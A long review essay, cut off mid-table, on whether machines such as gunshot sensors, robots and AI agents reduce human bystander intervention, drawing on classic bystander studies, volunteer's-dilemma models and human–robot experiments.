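# Do Autonomous Systems Displace Human Bystander Action?

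## How bystanders decide to act, and where a machine could change that

Bystander intervention is help that a person with no assigned duty gives in an emergency. The help can be direct, such as pulling two fighters apart, or indirect, such as phoning for an ambulance. Social psychologists have studied it since the 1960s. Their best-known finding, the bystander effect, is that a witness is less likely to help when other people are present than when alone.

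Many places where emergencies happen now contain machines that watch, warn or act. Microphones on lamp posts detect gunfire and notify the police, bedside monitors in hospitals sound alarms, some trains run without a driver, and AI agents can call for help. A person who knows such a machine is present might leave the response to it, or might act sooner because it alerted her to the problem. Bystander research has dealt almost entirely with the effect of other people, so it cannot settle which happens. It does show at which points in a person's decision another possible helper matters, and roughly how much.

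### The five steps and what interferes with them

The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley broke the decision to help into five steps. A bystander has to notice that something is happening, interpret it as an emergency, take responsibility for helping, know what kind of help to give, and then act. Failure at any step looks the same from the outside, because a person who never noticed the emergency and a person who understood it but waited for others both do nothing.

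Other people's presence can interfere early in a bystander's decision to act. A textbook chapter from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, describes an experiment in which Latané and Darley let white smoke drift into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. People working alone noticed the smoke after about 5 seconds, while in groups of three the first person to notice took more than 20 seconds. Within four minutes, 75% of those working alone had reported the smoke, compared with 12% of the groups. In five of the eight groups, nobody reported it even when it had filled the room.

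Psychologists usually explain such results by three processes. The first, diffusion of responsibility, means feeling less obliged to act because others could act too. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, pointed out that blame for doing nothing spreads over the group in the same way, and that a witness who cannot see the others can tell herself that somebody must have called for help already. The second, pluralistic ignorance, occurs in the smoke-filled room, where each person takes the others' calm faces as a sign of safety, although the others are just as unsure and are looking around for the same reason. The third, evaluation apprehension, is the fear of other people's judgement, especially of looking foolish by making a fuss over nothing.

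### The seizure experiment

Darley and Latané wanted to isolate the effect of merely believing that others were present. They recruited 72 students at New York University, 59 women and 13 men, for what they described as a discussion of personal problems at college. Each student sat alone in a small room with headphones and a microphone. The other voices were all recordings. A switching device supposedly turned on one microphone at a time, for about two minutes, so the student could hear whoever was speaking but could not talk to the other listeners or find out what they were doing.

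One speaker said, with some embarrassment, that he was prone to seizures. On his second turn he became incoherent, begged for help and choked. His microphone cut out 125 seconds after the turn began. The researchers timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the seizure to an assistant down the hall, and stopped the trial after six minutes.

| Other bystanders the student believed were listening | Students | Reported before the microphone cut out | Average time to respond |
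|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Every student who believed no one else was listening eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62% of those who believed four others were listening.

Darley and Latané began their research in response to newspaper reports that 38 neighbours watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964 and neither helped nor called the police. *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping* (Manning, Levine and Collins, 2007) found no evidence in the legal records of 38 eyewitnesses or of general inaction. Three eyewitnesses testified at the trial. One of them had shouted and driven the attacker off, and the final attack took place in a stairwell that none of the three could see.

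The experiment does not depend on the story, and one of its less famous variations is relevant to machines. In it, the other listener was supposedly a premedical student who sometimes worked in a hospital emergency ward. If people defer to whoever is more competent, reporting should have dropped, but all five women in this condition reported the seizure, after 60 seconds on average. Five people are far too few to establish anything, but Darley and Latané suggested that the result reflects a difference between direct intervention, which often takes skill or strength, and reporting, which anybody can do. If so, a very capable machine might discourage people from attempting first aid and still leave them as ready as before to raise the alarm.

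The students also had little insight into what had influenced them. Those who believed others were listening said they had been aware of them but that this had not affected their behaviour, though the response rates show that it had. Surveys that ask people whether a camera or an alarm system would change what they do therefore deserve some suspicion, whether people answer yes or no.

The students who stayed in their rooms were also concerned. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and when the experimenter came in they often asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané had the impression that these students had never decided against helping and were still undecided when time ran out. Nobody who had failed to report within three minutes after the fit ever did so. If inactive bystanders are usually undecided, a fairly small push in the first minute could make them much more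 or much less likely to help.

### How large the effect is, and when it shrinks

The result has held up as a general pattern. Barleben and O'Mahony, in *Bystander Effect*, summarise a 1981 review by Latané and Steve Nida, in which people helped more often alone than in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75% of lone witnesses helped, compared with fewer than 53% of those with others.

Thirty years later, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, pooled 105 independent effect sizes from more than 7,700 participants and found an overall effect of g = −0.35. The statistic g gives the difference between two groups in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely individuals differ, and the minus sign means that people helped less when others were present. The effect is real but fairly modest, and much smaller than the drop from 85% to 31% in the seizure study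 would suggest.

The bystander effect was weaker when people perceived the situation as dangerous, when an attacker was present, and when helping carried a physical cost. Fischer and colleagues explain this with the arousal-cost-reward model, in which people recognise dangerous emergencies faster and more clearly, and the resulting agitation pushes them to help. Other bystanders can also be useful to someone who intervenes, for example to break up a fight, and the effect was weaker when they could lend physical support.

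In an earlier experiment by Fischer's group, the presence of another bystander reduced helping much less when the attacker was large. According to the magazine The Psychologist, participants could help a woman when a man became violent towards her. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of those sitting alone went to help, compared with 6% of those sitting with another supposed participant. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%.

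Some later accounts say the bystander effect reverses in dangerous situations. Levine (2025), in *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, writes that the effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies, where more bystanders make intervention more likely, and *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* contains a similar summary. Fischer and colleagues claim less. They report that the effect is weaker under danger and that, in certain dangerous emergencies, additional bystanders do not reduce helping. The relationship between bystanders also matters. In an experiment by Levine and Crowther (2008), in *The Responsive Bystander*, a larger group inhibited intervention in a scene of street violence when the bystanders were strangers and encouraged it when they were friends.

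A machine fits this pattern poorly because it usually cannot help restrain an attacker. Fischer and colleagues found the bystander effect weaker with genuine bystanders than with people who had been told to stay passive or who were present only virtually, and a silent camera seems closer to the passive or virtual bystanders than to a friend. That would suggest looking for displacement mostly in ambiguous, undramatic emergencies. The type of help may also matter. A machine could take over calling the police, and questionnaire respondents in *Bystanders’ Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* were more likely to say they would do that, or help the victim, if they were the only bystander. The number of bystanders made no such difference to whether they said they would confront the harasser.

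### What happens on real streets

Laboratory emergencies tend to be mild and involve few people, for both ethical and practical reasons. In *Would I be Helped?* (2020), Philpot, Liebst and colleagues instead studied surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in the inner cities of Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. On average, about 16 bystanders were present. The researchers counted bystanders as intervening if they tried to calm the conflict, for instance by gesturing, blocking, pulling an aggressor away or consoling a victim.

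At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts, and on average just under four did. The rates did not differ detectably between the three cities, although people regard central Cape Town as much less safe. Each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would intervene by 10%.

The researchers defined intervention broadly enough to include an open-handed calming gesture, but the footage had no sound, so they missed any spoken pleas. Most of the locations were nightlife districts, where many of the bystanders had probably been drinking. Philpot and colleagues state that their study does not test whether a given person is less likely to help when others are present. About three quarters of the people present did nothing that the researchers counted as intervention, which is compatible with diffusion of responsibility.

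City employees were watching all of these cameras live and began to record when they saw trouble coming, so the high rate of intervention occurred in streets already under electronic surveillance. At most, the footage shows that people can intervene often while cameras are being monitored. Without unwatched streets for comparison, we can't tell whether the cameras made people step in more or less, or whether anybody on the pavement was thinking about them.

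### Less help from each person, more help for the victim

It may seem contradictory that each person helps less in a group while the victim is more likely to get help. The arithmetic is simple, and Darley and Latané gave it in a footnote. If each of n bystanders helps with probability P, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them helps is

1 − (1 − P)ⁿ

The term in brackets is the chance that a given bystander does nothing, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that all of them do nothing. In the seizure experiment, each listener was much less likely to report in a larger group, but the victim's chance of getting help barely changed. A lone listener reported before the microphone cut out with probability 0.85. With two listeners at 0.62 each, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.38², or 86%. With five at 0.31 each, it is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%.

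The victim waited longer for help when more people were listening. Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds into the seizure, a victim had about a 50% chance of having received help with one listener, compared with no chance with five. In a cardiac arrest or a fire, such a delay could account for all of the harm.

The formula assumes that bystanders do not influence one another, so it can fail when they do. Stalder (2008), in *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*, re-examined the studies in the 1981 review and corrected a small error in them. Where bystanders knew of each other but could not see each other, the victim received help from a lone witness 82% of the time and from a group 89% of the time. The group figure is an estimate from the formula, because each "group" contained only one real participant. Where bystanders could see or talk to each other, group size had no clear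 effect on whether the victim received help, although a simple comparison of lone witnesses with groups favoured the lone witness. In studies with real people in the same place, one person alone helped 61% of the time, and at least one member of a pair helped 51% of the time.

In all of these settings, each individual was less likely to help as the group grew. The difference for the victim plausibly arises because people who can see each other's calm faces and hesitation hesitate together, so a larger group no longer makes the victim more likely to get help. Stalder cautions that the two sets of studies may have differed in other ways. Three studies of requests for help by e-mail or over the internet, where recipients cannot see each other, gave the same result as the separated groups, and two of those used actual groups.

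The same distinction applies to machines. Displacement is a fall in human intervention caused by the presence of a machine that might act or raise the alarm. Total response is the chance that help comes from anyone, human or machine. A sensor that reliably summons an ambulance could displace many phone calls and still raise the total response. A machine can also lower the total response, and more easily than another human bystander can. Another bystander always adds a potential helper, whereas a camera that nobody monitors adds none and may still lead a witness to believe that somebody has called.

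### Where a machine enters the decision

At each of the five steps, a machine could make a bystander more or less likely to act. This claim rests mostly on reasoning from the model, with a little evidence from studies of robots in public places.

A machine can help people notice an emergency by sounding an alarm or showing where the trouble is, but it can also make them less alert if they come to rely on its warnings. People also need to understand what the alarm means. In the field study *Peek into the ‘White-Box’* (2025), a robot on a university campus waved a flagpole to signal that it needed help. Nine passers-by said they had not realised it needed anything, and two of them thought it was greeting them. People began to read the gesture as a request only after the researchers added sound. Because it was the robot that needed help, the study provides evidence about signals but little about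 compassion for human victims.

When bystanders are interpreting an event, an alert that names the emergency removes the ambiguity that pluralistic ignorance depends on. A machine that stays silent may reassure them as another calm bystander would, because they assume a real fire would have set it off.

Displacement seems most plausible at the step where bystanders decide whether they are responsible for acting, because a machine can also call for help, and a bystander who assumes the call has already been made may now be right. People may also overestimate what the machine can do. In *From Agent Autonomy to Casual Collaboration* (2024), another study of robots that needed assistance, one participant explained, "I thought the robot was able to do everything itself", and ten said that one reason they didn't help was that they were just passers-by with no responsibility for it. But a machine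 could also give responsibility to a particular person, for example by addressing "you in the red coat" through a loudspeaker. The CNM chapter describes an experiment in about 400 internet chat groups, where a question addressed to one participant by name was answered in about 37 seconds, compared with 51 seconds for a question addressed to everybody.

Spoken instructions could tell bystanders what to do, but specialised equipment could also persuade them that experts should handle the matter. Three of the passers-by who met the campus robot said they felt unqualified and that it might need professional assistance.

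A machine can make the final step, acting, easier by speeding up access to help, or harder by making people afraid of being recorded. Help was harder to reach in 1964, when New York had no 911 number, as Manning and colleagues note, and officers did not always welcome calls to the local station. Concern about being judged can also benefit the victim. According to In-Mind's *Living in a safer world*, people may help more when others can see them, because helping improves their reputation, and a visible camera might have a similar effect if people imagine an audience behind it. *Encouraging bystander helping behaviour in a violent incident*, a virtual-reality study, used a learning algorithm to try to get bystanders to intervene.

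All of this applies to bystanders in the strict sense, people who are present when help is needed and have no assigned duty to give it. A duty-holder is someone whose job includes watching and responding, such as a nurse, a train operator or a reviewer who checks an AI system's work. Darley and Latané accounted for this difference in their experiment by telling the students that the experimenter would not be listening, because an obviously responsible person at the scene would have changed what everyone else felt obliged to do.

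A duty-holder's job largely settles the question of responsibility in advance, so a nurse cannot easily tell herself that a patient's collapse is somebody else's business. A machine can more easily make her less likely to notice the collapse, through automation complacency, which means checking a process less than its risks call for because a machine is handling or watching it. Bystanders and duty-holders can thus do less for different reasons, and a remedy that works for one group may not work for the other. Telling a stranger in the street that it is up to her to act, for example, may do nothing for a nurse who already knows that it is up to her.

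## Calculating whether a machine helper adds more than it displaces

Whether a machine leaves victims better off depends on three quantities. Let p be the chance that a person acts when no machine is present, q the chance that the machine succeeds, and h the chance that a person acts when the machine has failed. Help arrives if the machine succeeds, or if it fails and a person acts anyway, so the total response is

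q + (1 − q)h

Without the machine, the total response is simply p. The machine therefore helps only if

q > (p − h) / (1 − h)

Suppose people act in 80% of emergencies when there is no machine. If they still act in 60% of the emergencies that a machine misses, the machine has to succeed more than half the time to raise the total response rate, since (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5. If they act in only 20% of those emergencies, the threshold is 0.75. A machine that succeeds 60% of the time would raise the total response rate from 80% to 84% in the first case and lower it to 68% in the second.

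If one helper is enough, the formula doesn't include what people do when the machine succeeds, so average human activity is a poor guide to total response. Suppose the machines in two cities each succeed 70% of the time. In the first city, residents phone for help in 30% of the emergencies the machine catches and 60% of those it misses. In the second, the figures are 60% and 20%. Residents of the second city phone more often overall, in 48% of emergencies compared with 39%, but its total response is lower, at 76% compared with 88%.

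h is also the hardest of the three quantities to measure, because the machine doesn't record the emergencies it misses. To estimate it for gunshot sensors like those in Durham, North Carolina, someone has to find the shootings the sensors missed and count the calls about them. A low h doesn't prove displacement, because the machine may miss emergencies that are hard for anyone to detect, and people might have missed them before it was installed. The same problems arise when a human reviewer checks work that an AI monitor has already passed.

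### The volunteer's dilemma

The formula takes h as given, but predicting h requires a theory of how people respond to another possible helper. Game theory offers one. *Volunteer's Dilemma*, by the sociologist Diekmann (1985), describes a game in which each of n people gains b if at least one of them acts, and nothing otherwise. Each person who acts incurs a cost c, which is smaller than b. A player therefore does best to act if they expect nobody else to, and to stay out if they expect someone else to act. The paper links this game to Darley and Latané's diffusion of responsibility.

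The usual solution is a symmetric Nash equilibrium, in which everyone acts with the same probability and nobody could gain by changing only their own behaviour. Call that probability x. A person's action makes a difference only if all n − 1 others stay out, so acting is worth b(1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹ to her on average and costs c. In equilibrium the two are equal, which gives

(1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹ = c/b

Each person therefore stays out with probability (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), and nobody acts with probability (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If acting costs a fifth of the benefit, each of two people acts 80% of the time and both stay out 4% of the time. With five people, each acts 33% of the time and nobody acts 13% of the time. In this model, a larger group makes the victim less safe, unlike when each bystander acts with a fixed probability.

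### Adding a machine to the game

Now add a machine that succeeds with probability q, and suppose that everyone knows q but has to decide before finding out whether the machine has worked. A person's action now matters only if the other people stay out and the machine fails as well. The equilibrium condition becomes

(1 − q)(1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹ = c/b

Solving for 1 − x, raising it to the power n and multiplying by the machine's chance of failure gives the probability that no help comes from anyone:

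(c/b)^(n/(n−1)) × (1 − q)^(−1/(n−1))

This probability rises with q, so a better machine makes total failure more likely. The formula holds as long as people still sometimes act. Once q reaches 1 − c/b, acting is no longer worth the cost even for someone who is sure that the others will stay out. Everybody then leaves the matter to the machine, and total failure is 1 − q. With c/b = 0.2, the results are:

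| Machine's chance of success | Chance that each of two people acts | No help comes, two people | No help comes, five people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 80% | 4% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 8% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.96 | 0% | 4% | 4% |

With two people, a machine that works less than 96% of the time is worse than no machine. Each person keeps acting only while there is at least a 20% chance that everyone else, including the machine, will fail. When the machine takes over part of the work, that chance falls, and the other person relaxes until it is back at 20%. Because both people relax, the chance that everyone fails, including the machine, goes up.

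In the model, treating h as fixed can also give a misleading break-even point. With two people and a machine that works half the time, at least one person acts in 84% of the cases the machine misses, compared with 96% when there is no machine. Putting those figures into the threshold formula suggests that the machine would break even at q = 0.75. But if engineers raised q to 0.75, people would relax further, h would drop to 36%, and both the machine and the people would fail in 16% of cases.

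As long as the players sometimes act, each has an expected payoff of b − c with or without the machine, because the effort they save exactly offsets their loss from the extra failures. A victim who is not one of the players saves no effort, so the extra failures leave them worse off.

All of these percentages come from the model, not from measurements, so how far to believe them depends on how people behave in such games.

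### How real groups depart from the prediction

The original game predicts that in larger groups, each person is less likely to volunteer and the group is more likely to have no volunteer. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) notes that experiments tend to support the first prediction but not the second.

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, tested groups of between 2 and 12 people. Individuals volunteered less in larger groups, but outcomes without a volunteer became rarer. In equilibrium, with the payoffs they used, the chance of no volunteer would instead rise from about 6% in pairs to 22% in groups of twelve. James Bland fitted a model to the same data in *Application*, a chapter on estimating such games. His volunteering rates of 67% in pairs and 20% in groups of twelve imply that the chance of no volunteer fell from about 11%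 to 7%. Goeree and his co-authors explain the pattern by adding noise to the equilibrium, so that people usually choose the option that pays better but sometimes err. In a large group, where almost everyone ought to stay out, these errors mostly produce extra volunteers.

The excess of volunteers is even more striking in very large groups. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had 648 people play once in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. The benefit was 10 euros, and volunteering cost either 5 or 8. In the group of about 100 with the lower cost, 21% of people volunteered, compared with an equilibrium rate of less than 1%. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, but only 67% of the groups of three did at the lower cost and 41% at the higher. She ran only one group per cost level at each of the two largest sizes, so the individual rates there are more informative than the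 group outcomes.

Players in those experiments were paid if anyone volunteered, which is quite different from watching a stranger in trouble. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *The Volunteer’s Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, came closer by giving some of his 80 participants the role of victim. A victim started with 20 points and lost one each second until a bystander paid 4 points to stop the loss. The bystander got nothing in return.

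| Bystanders | Chose to help immediately | Chose never to help | Victims helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.7% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 17.9% | 28.6% | 92.9% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 35.3% | 98.2% |

The groups differed mostly in when people helped. People were still willing to pay but hoped that somebody else would do so first. About 30% of participants did not help in any condition, and Campos-Mercade argues that larger groups protected victims because they were more likely to include someone willing to help.

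If these habits carry over to machines, the model's prediction of complete withdrawal at q = 0.8 is probably too pessimistic for a crowded street, where a few people would act anyway. It is less likely to be too pessimistic when only one or two witnesses are present.

### Which assumptions matter for a machine

The model assumes that people weigh the burden of helping against an outcome they care about, no matter who brings it about. But some people want to be the one who helps. Campos-Mercade cites an experiment by Bergstrom and colleagues in which this was true of 15% to 36% of participants. A machine's success gives these people no reason to hold back, and it can't reduce help from people who never help. Displacement should come mainly from those in between, who want the victim to be safe but would rather someone else helped.

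Correct beliefs about the machine matter more. In the two-person example with a machine that works half the time, total failure is 8% if both people know how reliable the machine is. If both wrongly believe that it works 80% of the time, neither acts and total failure is 50%. If they do not know the machine exists, total failure is 2%, half of what it was without the machine, so on this model an unreliable machine helps most when nobody relies on it. Beliefs about other people's beliefs also matter. In *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect* (2016), which used groups of two or five, participants' decisions to help varied with what they knew about whether the others knew that help was needed.

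Everyone in the model also decides at once, without seeing what the others or the machine do. Campos-Mercade's participants waited, and people who can see whether a machine has failed might also wait, then step in if it has. In that case h could stay high and the harm would come from delay. A sensor that fails silently gives people no cue to step in, so that case is closer to the model.

Finally, nobody in the game has a duty to act. A nurse who would be blamed for ignoring a collapse has a reason to act that does not shrink as the machine improves. If that reason outweighs the cost of acting, she acts whatever q is. Even a mild sense of purpose may weaken free riding. In *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) offered more than 2,000 online workers the chance to do an extra round of rating comments for hate speech,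 with a bonus for the whole team if at least one member volunteered. Between 51% and 55% volunteered in teams of 3, 30 and 300, and team size had no detectable effect. It did matter when the researchers told other workers that the extra round served no purpose beyond the money. Workers who thought a teammate was likely to volunteer were also more likely to volunteer themselves, the opposite of what the model predicts. The researchers suggest that people did not want to look selfish, a motive that a machine that does the work may not trigger.

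*Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (Ng and Clifton, 2026) offers a rival theory that doesn't involve free riding. In its model, a witness holds back for fear that someone will disapprove. If each of N witnesses disapproves with probability r, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ, which grows with the crowd. Someone who minds embarrassment twice as much as she enjoys approval, and who puts r at 12%, acts in front of three witnesses but not four. By this reasoning, a machine that cannot judge anybody should displace no human action, however reliable it is, but a camera that people are watching through might. The two theories therefore make different predictions about machines, though both predict a bystander effect among people.

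### Games with artificial players

Most experiments with artificial players use games in which everyone's contributions add up, so they bear on the volunteer's dilemma only indirectly. In *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), three people and three artificial agents had to raise a joint sum over ten rounds or face a 90% risk of losing the money they had left. *The art of compensation* (2022), which describes an experiment of this design, reports that mixed groups were no more successful than all-human ones, although the humans ended up with more money. This suggests that people contributed less and the agents made up the difference. The participants did not know which players were artificial, so they were responding to contributions rather than to the idea of a machine.

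Experiments that vary what people are told about an AI's involvement give mixed results. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) placed 236 people in groups of three humans and one bot, and found that cooperation did not differ significantly between groups told the bot was human and groups told it was an AI. *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) found that people gave 7.39 of their 20 tokens to a common pool when other members might consult an AI, compared with 9.53 when nobody could. In that experiment, the AI could only give advice and could not contribute in anyone's place.

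The closest test is a driving game in which pairs of online participants steered small robotic cars towards each other along a single-lane road (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023, *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*). One driver had to swerve and lose time, or both would crash and earn nothing, which makes the game a two-person volunteer's dilemma. In some pairs, an automatic system swerved both cars at the last moment if neither driver had.

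Without the system or any means of communicating, exactly one driver gave way in 34.6% of rounds and the cars crashed in 10.7%. With automatic steering, one driver gave way in only 4.7% of rounds, but crashes also became significantly rarer. People had largely stopped volunteering, and the outcome was safer because the machine almost always worked. This fits the model's prediction for a very reliable machine. The model predicts harm when the machine often fails, but the experiment did not test this. With a different system, which braked automatically but left the steering to the drivers, exactly one driver gave way in 48.6% of rounds, more often than with no system.

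In another experiment, the researchers switched automatic steering off after five of the ten rounds and told both drivers. One-sided giving way did not significantly recover in the remaining five rounds. With the machine off, q is zero and safety depends on what the drivers do, so a habit learned while it was working could put them at risk. But only 15 pairs played this version, and five rounds may be too few to show how long the habit lasts.

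## Experiments with a machine that could also act

In the driving game, people largely stopped giving way once a machine could do it for them. Whether a witness to an emergency would also leave the job to a machine depends partly on why people are less likely to help when other bystanders are present. If they hold back because others look calm or might judge them, a machine may make little difference. But if they hold back because somebody else could help, any machine that can help might also make them less likely to act. Psychologists have tested these explanations by including bystanders who plainly cannot help.

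### Bystanders who cannot help

In *Young Children Show the Bystander Effect in Helping Situations*, Plötner, Over and colleagues (2015) tested 60 five-year-olds. While each child sat colouring, an experimenter knocked over a cup of coloured water and tried to keep it from running onto the floor. Paper towels lay out of her reach. Over 90 seconds she made her need more and more obvious, first groaning and eventually asking whether somebody could pass her the towels.

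Some children were alone with her. Others shared the room with two children of about their own age, whom the researchers had coached to keep drawing. In a third group, the two coached children could see everything but were confined behind a cardboard wall.

Nineteen of the 20 children who were alone helped, as did 19 of the 20 whose companions were fenced in, but only 11 of the 20 whose companions were free to move. Children looked at their companions about equally often whether or not the companions were fenced in, which makes it unlikely that they were copying the companions' calm. In interviews afterwards, about half of the children in the alone and fenced-in groups said that helping had been their job, compared with 12% of those whose companions were free to move. This is unusually clear evidence of diffusion of responsibility, though the accident was minor and the groups were small.

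The one effect of the fenced-in companions was that children took longer to help than when they were alone, perhaps because the scene was more complicated to take in. Nearly half of the children with free companions said they had not known how to help, although the experimenter had shown them how to use the towels and then asked for the towels. This was probably an excuse, since most of the children who said it had not helped.

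Korte (1970), *Group Influences on the Helpfulness of Accident Witnesses*, reported a similar test with adults 45 years earlier. Sixty male students heard over an intercom what sounded like the experimenter having a severe asthma attack. Half of them believed that the other two participants were strapped down for physiological recordings. Of these students, 50% went and found the experimenter, compared with 37% of those who thought the others could get up. The difference is in the same direction as in the children's results, but it amounts to four people and could easily be chance.

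Korte also varied what the students heard from the other participants. He expected more students to help when the others recognised the emergency aloud, with remarks such as "He sounds in serious trouble", but only 35% did, compared with 55% when the others said nothing. The pattern was the same among students who thought the others were strapped down, so expecting the others to go does not easily explain it. With 20 students per condition, the difference may be due to chance. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a machine that announces an emergency will always bring more people to help.

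A bystander's skill can also change the kind of help others give. In the seizure experiment, all five women who thought the other listener had worked in an emergency ward reported the seizure. But when Schwartz and Clausen (1970), in *Responsibility, norms, and helping in an emergency*, repeated the study with 179 undergraduates, women responded more slowly when other bystanders were present, and more slowly still when one of them had medical training. With a trained bystander present, women reported the seizure more often but gave direct help less often. The presence of others did not significantly slow the men.

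Bystanders shifted from helping directly to reporting, as one would expect when the robot beside them had medical skills. This result is less reassuring about a sensor that can only call for help, because people might leave that task to it.

### The balloon, the robot and the broken pump

All of those bystanders were human. In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020) used Cozmo, a small commercial robot, instead. They were mainly interested in people's sense of agency, the feeling of controlling an outcome through one's own action.

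In the first experiment, 30 adults sat facing the robot across a screen that lay flat on a table. A balloon on the screen swelled towards a pin, and the player could stop it by tapping a cube. Players always lost points for stopping the balloon, but they lost fewer if they waited. A very early stop lost them between 46 and 60 points, and a stop after the balloon had passed half its full size lost them between 1 and 15. If the balloon burst, they lost 80 to 100. The balloon's speed varied and increased at an unpredictable moment, so players who waited for the smallest loss sometimes waited too long.

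Each player did 60 trials alone, with Cozmo in sleep mode away from its cube, and 60 with Cozmo beside its cube and able to tap it. If the robot stopped the balloon, the player lost no points. The researchers programmed it to step in on 60% of these shared trials, and only if the player had not acted by the time the balloon was 90% inflated. After every trial, players rated how much control they had felt over the number of points lost, from 1 (none) to 8 (full).

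The balloon burst in 20.8% of trials when people played alone and in 14.3% when they played with the robot, which stopped it in 31.2% of the shared trials. When players stopped the balloon themselves, they rated their control at an average of 6.50 alone and 6.23 with the robot. They lost slightly fewer points in the shared trials, so worse results cannot account for the lower rating.

In a second experiment, the researchers told 30 new players that one air pump worked properly and that another was old and sometimes broke down before the balloon burst. The old pump "failed" on the same schedule as Cozmo's taps, so it prevented bursts as the robot had, but without appearing to act. Bursts fell from 10.9% with the new pump to 5.7% with the old one, which stopped inflating the balloon in 34.6% of its trials. Players rated their control almost the same with both pumps, at 5.82 and 5.72.

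In a third experiment, each player had one session with the robot, Cozmo, and one with a human partner. The human partner sat behind a screen with only a hand visible and followed cues from headphones to act on the robot's schedule. The 26 players with usable data rated their control at 6.58 on average when alone and 6.28 with a partner, and the drop did not differ detectably between robot and human partners.

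Ciardo and colleagues conclude that people felt less in control because they saw the robot as an agent with intentions. On this account, thinking about what a partner might do makes it harder to choose one's own action, which reduces the feeling of control over it. The pump would not have this effect because it had no plans for people to think about.

The pump is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Reported control fell by 0.27 points with the robot and by 0.10 with the pump, but these were different groups of people, and the researchers did not test whether the two drops differed. The pump players also used a keyboard instead of a cube, stopped the balloon earlier and gave lower ratings throughout, possibly because talk of a faulty pump made the whole set-up seem unreliable. Players who found Cozmo more lifelike or intelligent did not report more or less control than other players.

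### How much people left to their partner

The researchers concentrated on the ratings, but their figures also show how often people acted. In the first experiment, people playing alone stopped the balloon in 79.2% of trials. With the robot, they stopped it in 54.5%, the share left after subtracting the bursts and the robot's own stops. Part of this apparently large displacement of human action is an artefact, because Cozmo stepped in with a tenth of the inflation still to go. Anyone who meant to act in that last tenth lost the chance, and the trial was counted as a stop by the robot.

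The trials in which the robot did nothing give a fairer comparison. They made up 40% of the shared trials, and a balloon could burst only in those, assuming the robot always worked when it was supposed to. Balloons burst in 14.3% of all shared trials, or about 36% of the trials in which Cozmo did nothing. People acted in the other 64%, which is an estimate of h from the previous section, the chance that a person acts when the machine has failed. The same calculation is possible for all three experiments.

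| Partner | Player acted, alone | Player acted, all shared trials | Player acted when the partner did not (estimate) | Bursts, alone | Bursts, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, first experiment | 79% | 55% | 64% | 20.8% | 14.3% |
| Old pump | 89% | 60% | 86% | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Robot, third experiment | 91% | 49% | 82% | 9.1% | 7.4% |
| Human, third experiment | 92% | 55% | 80% | 8.3% | 8.1% |

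Removing the artefact shrinks the drop with the robot in the first experiment from about 25 percentage points to 15. In the third experiment, the drop is about 9 points with the robot, 12 with the human partner and only about 3 with the pump, even though players left as many trials to the pump as to the robot. They seem to have waited for the pump and then stepped in when it kept going.

These estimates come from averages, and nobody has tested them for significance. They also depend on the partner never missing a cue. Cozmo received its commands over Wi-Fi and could be slow, so some bursts may have occurred in trials where it was meant to act. If so, people were less passive than the table suggests.

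Some bursts must have been attempts that came too late rather than decisions to leave the matter to the robot. Players had good reason to wait until Cozmo's chance to act had passed, because they would keep all their points if it tapped. If it did nothing, they had very little time to react. A visible machine failure might be expected to cause this kind of harm from delay.

The total response (the chance that either the player or the partner stopped the balloon) rose from 79% to 86% in the first experiment. It would have reached about 92% if people had remained as active as they were alone, so their reliance on the robot removed nearly half of its potential benefit. Reliance on the human partner removed almost all of the potential benefit because, at those rates of acting, the break-even formula requires a partner to succeed about 59% of the time, and this one succeeded 60% of the time. The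 threshold for the robot in the first experiment was about 42%.

The players were not bystanders in the strict sense, because they had an assigned task and nobody was in trouble. The only losses were points with no cash value. When the robot acted, it lost points, and letting a toy robot lose points is easier to justify than letting an injured person wait. The experiments show that people adjust to a machine that can act, but not how far they would adjust if somebody's safety were at stake.

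### Bobby, who could act or only watch

A physical robot may not be necessary. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*, ran a similar game online, in which players had to stop a growing circle before it turned red. The players' partner was "Bobby", a smiling emoji that the researchers introduced as a virtual artificial partner. A simple program made Bobby step in on 30% of trials, and only after the circle had passed 80% of its maximum size.

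The first experiment's analysis included 123 players, who rated their control over the outcome at an average of 69 out of 100 when they worked alone and 63 when Bobby could act. The second experiment, with 102 players, added trials in which Bobby's face appeared in the corner of the screen and players knew it was watching them but could not intervene.

| Second experiment | Rated control (1–100) | Trials in which the player acted |
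|---|---|---|
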